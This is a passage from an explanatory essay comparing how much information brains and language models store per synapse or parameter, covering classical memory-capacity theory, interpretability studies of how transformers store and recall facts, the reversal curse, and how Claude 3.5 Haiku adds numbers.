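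Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely", though one part of it has some support. According to Gwern, recent work on training language models with little data favours larger models, repeated passes through the data and heavy regularisation (keeping a network from fitting its examples too closely). But that work doesn't show that the brain does the same or forgets in order to generalise.

Of the explanations here, Gwern's comes closest to linking storage density with reasoning. If it were true, a model that memorised a lot might rely on shortcuts where a person would use a general rule. But density would not cause the shortcuts, because both they and the memorisation would come from how the model was trained. A model trained in the way Gwern describes could reason more like a person.

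### A weaker or stronger learning rule

Hinton suspects that models have a better learning rule than the brain. When a CBS interviewer suggested that AI systems are better at learning than the human mind, he replied, "I think they may be, yes" (excerpted in Digital Scholarship). Backpropagation is a plausible reason, since it adjusts every weight according to its effect on the final error.

A synapse probably has much less information to learn from, such as the activity of the two neurons it connects and nearby chemical signals. If the brain has to learn from such local information, many of its synapses may be poorly trained, so they would store little while still counting towards the 100 trillion. Gwern writes that the many biologically plausible learning rules proposed since 1949 all perform worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. Zheng and Meister also mention the constraints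 of such rules as a possible reason for inefficient storage.

But nobody has shown that most synapses are poorly trained. A model's weights start random too, so a random start would not put the brain at a disadvantage. The artificial rules may also be worse than the one the brain uses.

Because intake is limited, a better learning rule could increase what people remember by at most 25-fold. A poor rule could have a larger effect on density if it made the brain use extra synapses to store the same knowledge. No one knows what fraction of synapses learn anything useful, but if it were only one in 1,000, density would be 1,000 times lower than it could be.

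The brain's learning rule may instead be the stronger one. At 0.08 bits per parameter, GPT-4 stores about 144 billion bits. If it learned them from 15 trillion tokens, it stored about 0.01 bits per token. A person who remembers a billion bits after hearing or reading a billion words has stored 1 bit per word, about 100 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of the person's bits came from sights and sounds, and much of the model's training text repeats information it has already stored.

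More direct comparisons don't clearly show whether brains or networks learn better either. Gwern notes that GPT-3 can memorise whole pages after training on them once, which most people can't do without special techniques. When networks get roughly as much data as a child or an animal, they often seem to learn about as efficiently. The brain's low storage density could therefore come from a poor learning rule that wastes synapses, or from an excellent one that gets very little data.

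## What storage density can and cannot show about a mechanism

Theorists can take a simple memory network, keep its wiring and method of recall fixed, change only the rule that sets the weights, and calculate how many bits it can store per synapse. These networks are far simpler than a brain or a language model, but theorists can use them to test directly whether a large difference in density requires a large difference in mechanism, which nobody can do by giving a brain a new learning rule.

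### The limit for a single threshold unit

A threshold unit, or perceptron, is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose it has to memorise p input patterns, each with a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. Each label carries one bit, so the unit's capacity in bits is the largest p for which there are usually weights that reproduce every label.

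Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, found this number by counting labellings. For example, a unit with two inputs has two weights, and a straight line through the origin separates its +1 and −1 outputs. If the unit labels four points, no two of which lie on the same line through the origin, then turning the line through a full circle flips each point's label twice. These eight flips give eight different labellings, which is half of the 2⁴ = 16 possible.

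Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the general formula by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings of p points that a unit with N weights can produce. When a new point arrives, every old labelling can continue with at least one label for it. The labelling can continue with either label if the border can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny nudge then puts the point on one side or the other. Forcing the border through a point uses up one weight's worth of freedom, so this is possible for C(p, N−1) of the old labellings. Therefore

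C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

A single point can have either label, and working up from there gives

C(p, N) = 2 × Σ (p−1 choose i), for i from 0 to N−1

where "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick i items from n. For four points and two weights, this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, as before.

When p = 2N, the unit can produce half of all labellings, for any N. In large units, this fraction falls sharply around that point. With 1,000 weights, a unit can produce about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points but only 1.5% of the labellings of 2,100. A large unit can therefore store about two random labels, or 2 bits, per weight. This limit arises because all the labels have to share the same weights. It doesn't come from rounding, because the weights in this calculation are exact real numbers.

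In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit by a method that also covers stricter requirements. She calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings gives every pattern its correct label, and found the number of patterns at which this fraction shrinks to nothing. She could also require each sum to clear zero by a margin κ, so that a slightly damaged pattern still gets the right answer. Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, use her formula for the number of patterns per weight, which is equivalent to

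α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (κ − t)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to κ

where φ is the standard bell curve. With no margin, the integral is ½ and the capacity is 2. With a margin of 1, which is the typical size of the sum for a random pattern, capacity falls to 0.52. Tolerance for noise therefore costs almost three-quarters of the capacity, although the unit computes its answer in the same way.

### The same recall with different weights

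The Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, connects each of N threshold units to all the others. A memory is a pattern of +1s and −1s across the units. Recall starts with the units set to a damaged version of the pattern, and they update repeatedly until they settle.

The usual Hebbian learning rule strengthens the connection between two units for every stored pattern in which they agree and weakens it for every pattern in which they differ. During recall, the correct pattern pushes each unit towards its proper value with a strength of 1, while the other patterns add random interference with a typical size of √(p/N), where p is the number of patterns and N is the number of units. At p = 0.138N, the interference is initially strong enough to flip about 0.4% of units to the wrong value. These errors add to the interference in the next update, and with slightly more patterns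 they multiply until recall collapses.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) credits this limit of about 0.14N patterns to a 1985 calculation by Amit and colleagues. Each pattern contains N bits and the network has about N² weights, so it stores roughly 0.14 bits per weight.

Now suppose the units and the method of recall stay the same, but a different rule sets the weights. It shows each unit the stored patterns over and over, and corrects the unit's weights whenever it gets its own value wrong. Each unit then faces the problem that Cover analysed, so the network can store up to 2N patterns, or 2 bits per weight. That is 14 times the Hebbian density. (The Hebbian rule gives both directions of a connection the same weight, so counting each pair once would halve the ratio to seven.)

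Part of this improvement comes from giving up robustness. At the limit of 2 bits per weight the margin is zero, so the network can hold a perfect pattern but can't reliably repair a damaged one. With a margin of 1, it would store 0.52 bits per weight, still almost four times the Hebbian figure. Even so, changing only the learning rule can change the density per connection more than tenfold, while every unit still sums its inputs and takes the sign.

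Researchers have since found a similar effect in a network that more closely resembles part of a language model. In a linear associative memory, a d × d table of weights turns the vector for a cue, such as a country, into a new vector, and the network picks the answer whose vector best matches the new one. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the best possible weights can store n random associations if d² is more than 2n ln n, and that no weights can if d² is less. The Hebbian rule needs about 8n ln n weights. Each association holds log₂ n bits, so these limits equal 0.72 and 0.18 bits per weight.

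Giorlandino and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers. Under the Hebbian rule, the right answer's score varies so much from cue to cue that it sometimes falls below the highest-scoring wrong answer. With the optimal weights, almost every right answer scores just above its strongest competitor.

Barnfield and colleagues also found that a small change to Hebbian weights is enough to reach the higher density. They fill most of the table with Hebbian weights, find the associations that fail or barely succeed, and correct them using a small reserved block. As the table grows, the fraction of it reserved for corrections and the fraction of associations that need correcting both shrink towards zero. The corrected table stores four times as much as one built with the Hebbian rule alone.

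### What few-state synapses cost

Real synapses have a limited range of strengths, which may be only a few. The on-off synapses of the Willshaw network, which Knoblauch and colleagues analysed, can still store 0.69 bits each. If learning has switched on a fraction q of the synapses, a very large network holds about

ln(1/(1−q)) × log₂(1/q) bits per synapse

The first factor rises as the network fills, and the second falls as false responses become more common. Their product is highest, at 0.69 × 1, when half the synapses are on, and drops to 0.35 when a tenth or nine-tenths are on.

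The Willshaw network stores five times as much per connection as the Hebbian Hopfield network, although its synapses are cruder. Each of its memories uses only a small fraction of the neurons, so the memories interfere less with one another. Capacity also depends on how storage is measured. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculate that a Willshaw network stores at most about 0.11 bits per synapse if it only has to distinguish patterns it has stored from new ones.

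A Willshaw network never switches a synapse off, so it eventually fills up and loses everything. Barrett and van Rossum studied a neuron that can keep learning because new patterns gradually overwrite old ones. Each pattern strengthens or weakens the neuron's synapses with some probability, and the neuron must distinguish patterns it has learned from ones it has not. A recent pattern can contribute up to one bit of information, and older ones contribute less as they fade.

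With two-state synapses, such a neuron can store at most about 0.115 bits per synapse. If half of its inputs are active in each pattern and it has few synapses, the best rule is to rewrite every synapse every time, so the neuron remembers only the latest pattern. When fewer than 11% of inputs are active, it works better to always strengthen synapses with active inputs but only occasionally weaken the others, so older memories survive longer. With very sparse patterns, this rule leaves two-thirds of the synapses in the weak state, not far from the roughly 80% found in experiments.

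The main limitation appears in neurons with many synapses. Beyond a critical number of synapses, the total information stored grows only with the square root of their number, so 100 times as many synapses store only ten times as much. The critical number is just a few synapses when half the inputs are active, and it rises as activity becomes sparser. Barrett and van Rossum estimate that real neurons are close to this number. Two-state synapses store about as much as synapses with continuous, unlimited strengths until the neuron reaches the critical number, after which adding more states increases storage up to a limit.

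These limits might explain a modest difference in density, but they can't explain the whole gap between a model and a person. Landauer's billion bits is only 0.00001 bits per synapse. For the square-root effect alone to reduce density from 0.115 to that level, a neuron would need more than 100 million times the critical number of synapses, but real neurons have only thousands of synapses.

### How many facts a transformer's layers can hold

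The linear memory has only one table of weights, while a transformer has attention and MLP layers. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) extended the theory to a transformer with one layer of each. The transformer had to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, then give the matching answer. They proved that it can do this perfectly if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors, and the attention layer is large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

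Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers of many shapes and found the largest set of random facts that each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set rose in proportion to the total number of parameters. With a fixed set of 1,024 facts, a transformer could make up for fewer MLP weights with more attention weights, and vice versa. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that removing the MLP layers made no difference after 1,000 exposures.

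Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with far fewer parameters, only about √N. A million facts would need roughly 1,000 parameters, again ignoring logarithmic factors. But Nichani and colleagues point out that networks of this kind need about √N bits of precision in each parameter, so the million facts would still take up about a million bits. They also prove that any storage method needs at least N log₂ M bits to recall N facts perfectly, if each fact has one of M equally likely answers.

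Ordinary training can't find such precise weights, and language models use only 16 bits or fewer per parameter. In practice, storage per parameter levels off. In Basareh and colleagues' experiments, it rose from 0.72 bits with the smallest datasets to just over 2 with the largest. They also tried fitting curves that keep rising, but a statistical test rejected those curves. Li reports Lu and colleagues' estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes through the data. Longer training would probably reduce that number, because Lu and colleagues' results kept improving up to 1,000 passes.

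### Is 2 bits per parameter the classical limit?

Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter matches the limit that Cover and Gardner found for a single threshold unit. In both cases, each stored item restricts the possible weights and each extra weight adds some freedom, so capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. This explains why both results can be expressed as a number of bits per weight, but not why that number is 2.

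The classical figure of 2 bits per weight depends on the task, as the token perceptron of Bocchi and colleagues illustrates. This single-layer model reads a sequence of token vectors, each of length d, and produces another vector. If the output only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary, the model stores two random patterns per weight, as Gardner's formula predicts. If the output must point within 45 degrees of a random target, the model stores only 2/d patterns per weight. With d = 1,000, a random direction would meet that requirement about once in 2⁵⁰⁰ tries, so each pattern carries about 500 bits. The capacity is therefore about 1 bit per weight instead of 2.

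Adding layers can also change the limit. According to *Capacity of Two-Layer Feedforward Neural Networks with Binary Weights*, the number of random labels that a two-layer network with W continuous weights and L hidden units can store is at least proportional to W and at most proportional to W ln L. Such a network may therefore store more labels per weight than a single unit can. A transformer has many layers and chooses among thousands of tokens, so there is no reason to expect its limit to be exactly 2.

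The measurements don't show that 2 is a special value either. Morris and colleagues found 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so 2 can't be a ceiling for transformers, and Allen-Zhu and Li found only 1 after 100 exposures. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) proposes a generalised Gardner capacity for the layers of language models. In one case it equals Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably, but this link between definitions doesn't make the two constants equal. The match at 2 is most likely a coincidence.

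### What a density can rule out

A high density can still be useful evidence, because it rules out mechanisms that can't reach it. Suppose a memory gave every item a vector at right angles to all the others, so that no two overlapped. Nichani and colleagues note that a table of d² weights could then store only d associations. With d = 1,000, that would be about 0.01 bits per weight. Language models store about 200 times as much per weight, so their facts must overlap, which is related to what researchers call superposition.

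A low storage density rules out very few mechanisms, because any mechanism can store less than its capacity. A Hopfield network with 1,000 units holds about 0.14 bits per weight when it stores 138 patterns and 0.001 when it stores one, using the same learning rule and recall method in both cases. We therefore can't infer which mechanism the brain uses from Landauer's low figure for people.

Equal densities in brains and models would not show that they use the same algorithm either. Cover's limit of two labels per adjustable weight applies whether the border between classes is flat, spherical or a more complicated curved surface. A unit with a spherical border effectively measures how far an input is from a centre, while an ordinary threshold unit compares a weighted sum with zero. The two units compute different things but have the same capacity per weight. Density also varies little between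 some very different designs. Giorlandino and colleagues replaced the single table of a linear memory with two thinner ones that had half as many weights in total. By their formula, this raises the best density only from 0.72 to about 0.89 bits per weight. Among language models, GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral all store about 2 bits per weight.

The same network can memorise answers or learn the rule that produces them, depending on the data. When Bocchi and colleagues give the token perceptron random answers, it can only memorise them. When a hidden rule of the right form produces the answers, and the examples supply as many equations as there are weights, only that rule fits, so the network can answer every new case correctly. A capacity measured with random data therefore doesn't show whether a network will memorise real data or learn a rule from it.

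Nichani and colleagues' transformer can recall the same fact in two ways. To find the capital of France, its attention layer can retrieve a mixture of every answer connected with France and another of every capital, and the model then outputs Paris because it is the only answer in both. Alternatively, attention can combine "France" and "capital", and the MLP can look up the answer for that pair. Both methods need a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts, even though they find the answer differently.

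## Tracing how a model stores and recalls facts

To find out how a model recalls a fact, researchers usually start with a prompt that stops just before the answer, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They then interfere with one part of the model at a time and measure how the prediction changes.

### From a name to an answer

In the standard account, attention in the early layers gathers the pieces of the name at its last token. "Beats" alone could mean many things, and the last token is the only one in the name that can draw on all of it, because tokens can't draw on later text. MLP layers then add stored facts about the company to the vector at that position. In later layers, attention picks out the attribute needed to complete the prompt and copies it to the prompt's final token, where the model makes its prediction.

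The idea that MLPs supply the knowledge comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each neuron has a key kᵢ, made up of the weights leading into it, and a value vᵢ, made up of the weights leading out. The layer's output is

MLP(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

so the better the input x matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds. Attention has keys and values too, but it computes them afresh from whatever text the model is reading, while those of an MLP stay the same once training ends. The paper suggested that keys detect patterns in the text and values favour the words that tend to follow.

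Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point in a model's computation where it recalls a fact. They ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the run without noise. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name, about a third of the way through the layers, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP layer's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

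Meng and colleagues also rewrote facts. They treated the second weight table W in one MLP as a linear associative memory. The simplest change that makes a key k return a new value v is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Any key at right angles to k gives the same output as before, but the outputs for keys that overlap with k change. Meng and colleagues adjusted the formula to change the outputs for common keys as little as possible. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one essentially every time, and 96% of the time when they reworded the question. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75% of the time, down from 78% before the edit. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert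 Millikan as an astronomer.

A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the model originally stored the fact there, because a strong new association could override an old one stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues later found that editing layers other than the ones tracing identifies can also change a fact.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from the subject's name to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. When they stopped the final word from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", in earlier layers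 reduced the probability by 35% to 45%. Information about what is being asked therefore seems to reach the final word before the answer does.

To see what the model had added to a name, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the name's last token into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, almost half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. The right answer was usually present in the subject's vector but not prominent, with an average rank of about 1,000. For 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer then moved the answer to first place.

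Some attention layers also stored facts. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the weights of one attention head (one of several units that run in parallel in a layer) linked the subject directly to the answer.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models. The early MLPs again mattered most in the GPT and LLaMA families, but early attention layers mattered more in Alibaba's Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on one of them. The evidence for the attention finding was mixed. Freezing the attention layers in their noisy state barely reduced the effect, which conflicts with the finding, while switching the layers off completely supported it. The three-stage account therefore describes some transformers better than others, though all of them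 use the same basic parts.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts about invented subjects, such as their birthplaces and occupations. Each subject had its own token, and the model stored the facts in that token's embedding, which was roughly the sum of the vectors for the subject's attributes. The MLP learned only to select the requested attribute. To confirm this, they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a new set of facts. The network answered correctly without further training, which would be impossible if the MLP had stored the old facts.

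This arrangement still needs a similar number of parameters in total. It is also easier in a small experiment than in a real model, where a name often consists of several tokens that it shares with other names. Geva and colleagues found few facts in the embeddings of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in such models the same structure might form in the middle layers, after the model has combined the name's tokens.

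In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs by hand that act as key–value memories for a chosen list of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the number of parameters grows no faster than the theoretical minimum. An MLP can therefore store facts efficiently, but whether a trained model uses it that way depends on the model and the data.

### Three features in two dimensions

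A language model represents far more features than it has neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons in its MLPs, so it could store only about 4.7 million facts if each neuron stood for one. Superposition avoids this limit by representing features as overlapping directions in activation space instead of giving each its own neuron.

A network with two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, by spacing them evenly around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). It represents several features at once by adding their vectors. To check whether a feature is present, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

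| Features present | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the network can set negative readings to zero and recover the right answer. When A and B occur together, they interfere, so each appears at half strength. When all three occur, they cancel out and the network detects nothing.

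Interference matters little if features are rare. Suppose there are three features that occur independently. If each is present 1% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 1% of the cases where any is present. If each is present half the time, that share rises to 57%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly gives two conditions for superposition: features must be sparse, and the network must be able to tolerate some interference.

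The example also shows why single neurons can be hard to interpret. The first neuron has a value of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so its activity depends on all three features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Several results link superposition to crowding. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks with more features than dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found an example in a real language model, where three neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases. Their summed activity distinguished "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers observed.

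But mixed neurons also have causes other than crowding. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce them even when neurons outnumber features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), small networks had 1,000 features to represent in 39 dimensions, and the number they represented varied with the strength of weight decay, so training settings affect superposition even when crowding stays the same.

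Some apparent superposition may come from shared spelling. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may only be detecting the word "bank", rather than combining two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neurons' responses to the same word with different meanings and to different words with the same meaning. Sharing a word consistently produced more overlap than sharing a meaning, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore overstates how tightly a model has packed its concepts.

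### Looking for facts neuron by neuron

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out exactly how neurons look up a fact. They studied a narrow task in a model with 2.8 billion parameters: recalling whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes with two-token names, they reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers. Early attention supplied the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and the five layers produced the correct sport from this sum 86% of the time.

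After adding the names together, the model still has to identify Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players without also identifying "Michael Duncan" as one. A purely linear calculation can't do this, because its scores for the two real players always add up to the same total as its scores for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". Some neurons must respond to a combination of names, and the team tested two ideas about how they do this.

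The simpler idea was that individual neurons recognise whole names in one step. A neuron that adds 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtracts 1, and ignores negative results responds only when both are present. Each such neuron could serve several athletes and supply everything the model knows about them. This failed three tests:

- Cutting the connections between the five layers damaged recall, so the layers were not working independently.
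- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for eight others.
- In the neurons that directly affected the answer, typically only about 23% of the response to the combination of names arose in the neuron itself. Earlier layers had already computed the rest.

The other idea was that the early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, like a hash function, and the later layers look up the sport for that code. If the early layers only scrambled names, their outputs would contain no information about the sport, but a simple classifier could partly predict the sport from them and improved gradually from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for real athletes than for made-up combinations of their names. A weaker version of the idea may still be true, because the early layers broke up much of the linear structure,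 but the team found that version very hard to test.

One neuron did distinguish baseball players from other athletes fairly well. Switching it off raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron responded to other things, including the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

The team concluded that they had mostly failed, and recommended treating these layers as a lookup table whose contents researchers can read but whose internal workings they may never understand. They argue that memorisation has little structure to find. Nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball, so there is no reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps between the two. The failure is weak evidence that models reason strangely, because a lookup involves hardly any reasoning. The study also covered only 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons,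 which left many possible explanations open.

### Learning to memorise

Nguyen and colleagues also used the random 100-bit sequences from their capacity measurements to study how networks learn to memorise. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The network had learned something about memorising that was useful for any sequence.

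They call this meta-memorisation and measured how it grew during training. A sequence's rank k is its place in order of frequency, and the chance of seeing it at any step is proportional to 1/k. The number of exposures a network needed to memorise it fell as k^(−α), with α about 0.7 in twelve-layer networks and 0.85 in one-layer networks. A sequence ten times as rare therefore needed only a fifth or a seventh as many exposures. Since networks memorised rare sequences later in training, each exposure must have become more effective. The rate of memorisation grew with training time t roughly as

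t^(α/(1 − α))

which gives exponents of about 2.3 and 5.7. Doubling the training time would make each step about 5 or 50 times as effective, though small errors in α have a large effect on these numbers. The growth eventually stopped, and it lasted longer in larger networks.

The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the replacement sequences from a single exposure. Luck can't explain this, because the chance of correctly guessing at least 90 of 100 random bits is about 1 in 65 quadrillion. But most sequences took more exposures.

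To find out where the memories were, Nguyen and colleagues saved a one-layer network just before the switch to new sequences and again after it had learned them and forgotten the old ones. They put the old MLP weights into the later network, kept its newer attention weights, and tested it without further training. It recalled the old sequences better than chance, so much of the information specific to them must have been in the MLP, and the new attention weights could still make some use of it. Recall was only partly restored, so the MLP and attention weights had also adapted to each other.

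Nguyen and colleagues also tested what attention contributes. They gave the network 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained a simple classifier to identify each one from the network's internal activity. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time when it used the output of attention, but stayed below 50% when it used the output of the MLP. Its accuracy on the MLP output also fell as training continued, presumably because the MLP was turning the sequence's identity into a prediction of the next bit. The attention heads had mostly learned to read fixed positions in the sequence, which works equally well for any data. When the researchers froze attention and trained only the MLP on new sequences, the MLP learned them better if attention had been trained for longer beforehand.

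They therefore propose that attention produces a compact description of the sequence so far, and the MLP uses it to find the matching memory and predict what comes next. Larger networks can pass on a more detailed description, which would explain why they memorise faster. A simplified mathematical model with a separate memory store behaved the same way. One version recovered its accuracy on new sequences even with the part that produced the descriptions frozen.

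Where a transformer stores its memories evidently depends on what the task allows. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the embeddings held the facts and the MLP was general-purpose, which seems to contradict Nguyen's result, but their networks had a token for every subject. Nguyen's networks had only two tokens, one and zero, so their token embeddings could not hold 100,000 sequences. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

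### Recall in people

Human memory also works from cues. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) argues that the brain compares a cue with stored keys and retrieves a mixture of the associated values, weighted by how well each key matches. Transformer attention is a special case of the same formula. The paper proposes that the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values, much as a book's index lists page numbers for text found elsewhere in the book.

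Rats that learned to expect a shock in one cage froze only in that cage a day later, but after a week they also froze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the original cage made the memory specific again, unless their hippocampus was damaged. In birds that hide food, the hippocampus had a distinct pattern of activity for each of more than 100 hiding places, and the pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food.

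People can often tell that they know something before they can recall it, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Gershman and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain can match a key without retrieving its value. Language models may have a similar signal, since early MLPs respond more strongly to familiar names. Nanda and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses this signal to detect which facts it has stored.

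The brain and a transformer differ mainly in how they divide up learning. *Perspective* (2026) describes how the hippocampus quickly records single events, which the brain gradually consolidates into the cortex. A transformer has no separate store of past events. Its attention keys and values last only as long as the text it is reading, and everything it retains from training is in one set of weights. New learning can therefore overwrite old learning, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues replaced their data.

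Gershman and colleagues argue that people forget mainly because they can't find memories that are still stored. In one experiment, people became less likely over time to recall where a word had appeared, but when they did, they were as precise as before. Better cues, repeated attempts or waiting can also bring back memories that seemed lost. These findings show that some forgotten memories survive, but not that all do, because a failure to recall could mean either that the memory is gone or that nobody has found the right cue. If many do survive, Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is too low, although people take in information too slowly for the total to exceed about 25 billion bits.

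Models can also lose access to information that remains in their weights. Gershman and colleagues cite a proof that a linear layer's weights equal their starting values plus a contribution from every training step, so in a sense nothing is ever erased. But later contributions can cancel earlier ones, and the individual contributions can't be recovered from the sum alone. Nguyen's swap also doesn't show that old memories remain in the new weights, because it restored saved weights.

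### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can learn a fact stated in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they described the director and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). A fair test must use a valid inverse. For example, "Ann is Bob's mother" implies that Bob is Ann's child, not that Bob is Ann's mother.

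Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both orders. Meng and colleagues' edits also worked in only one direction.

Reversal failures seem to come from the order of prediction, not from a failure to understand inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. The training objective matters too. On one reversed task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM reached about 80% accuracy, while Llama, which learns only to predict the next token, scored zero.

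Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had learned to recall facts in reverse. They trained the models to fill in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. Reverse accuracy on the invented celebrities rose from almost zero to 86% in one type of model and 45% in another, but fell back to zero if training never required the model to predict the name. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish these pairs from other pairs of facts. The models had apparently stored each direction as a separate entry, although the test might have missed a more complicated link between the two.

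Storing a fact in two separate entries wastes space, because it takes up to twice as many bits without adding any knowledge. Transformers don't always do this, since Basareh and colleagues' well-tuned networks used relations that work both ways.

A model can usually reverse a fact that is in the text it is reading, even when it can't reverse one from training. *Latent learning* (2025) therefore added a system that retrieved relevant training examples and inserted them into the text the model was reading, which reduced many failures of this kind. The paper suggests that the hippocampus may help people in a similar way, by bringing back an experience so that they can draw new conclusions from it.

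People also have trouble recalling things in reverse. Few can recite the alphabet backwards as easily as forwards, though someone who has just learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film can usually say who directed it. The reversal experiments tested only models, so nobody knows yet how much people and models would differ on the same invented facts.

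## Comparing how models and people compute

Researchers can test the claim about reasoning procedures without measuring storage. They choose a task, work out what steps a model takes, and compare them with the steps people take. Addition suits this well because most people know how they do it. They learned at school to add the last digits, carry a 1 if necessary, and then add the tens.

### Adding 36 and 59

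In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so they built a substitute for the model's MLP layers out of 30 million features, which often represent recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they mapped which features activated which others. They then suppressed or added features in the original model to check whether its output changed as they expected from the map.

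When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum of about 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. The estimate can be off by a few without changing the answer, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105.

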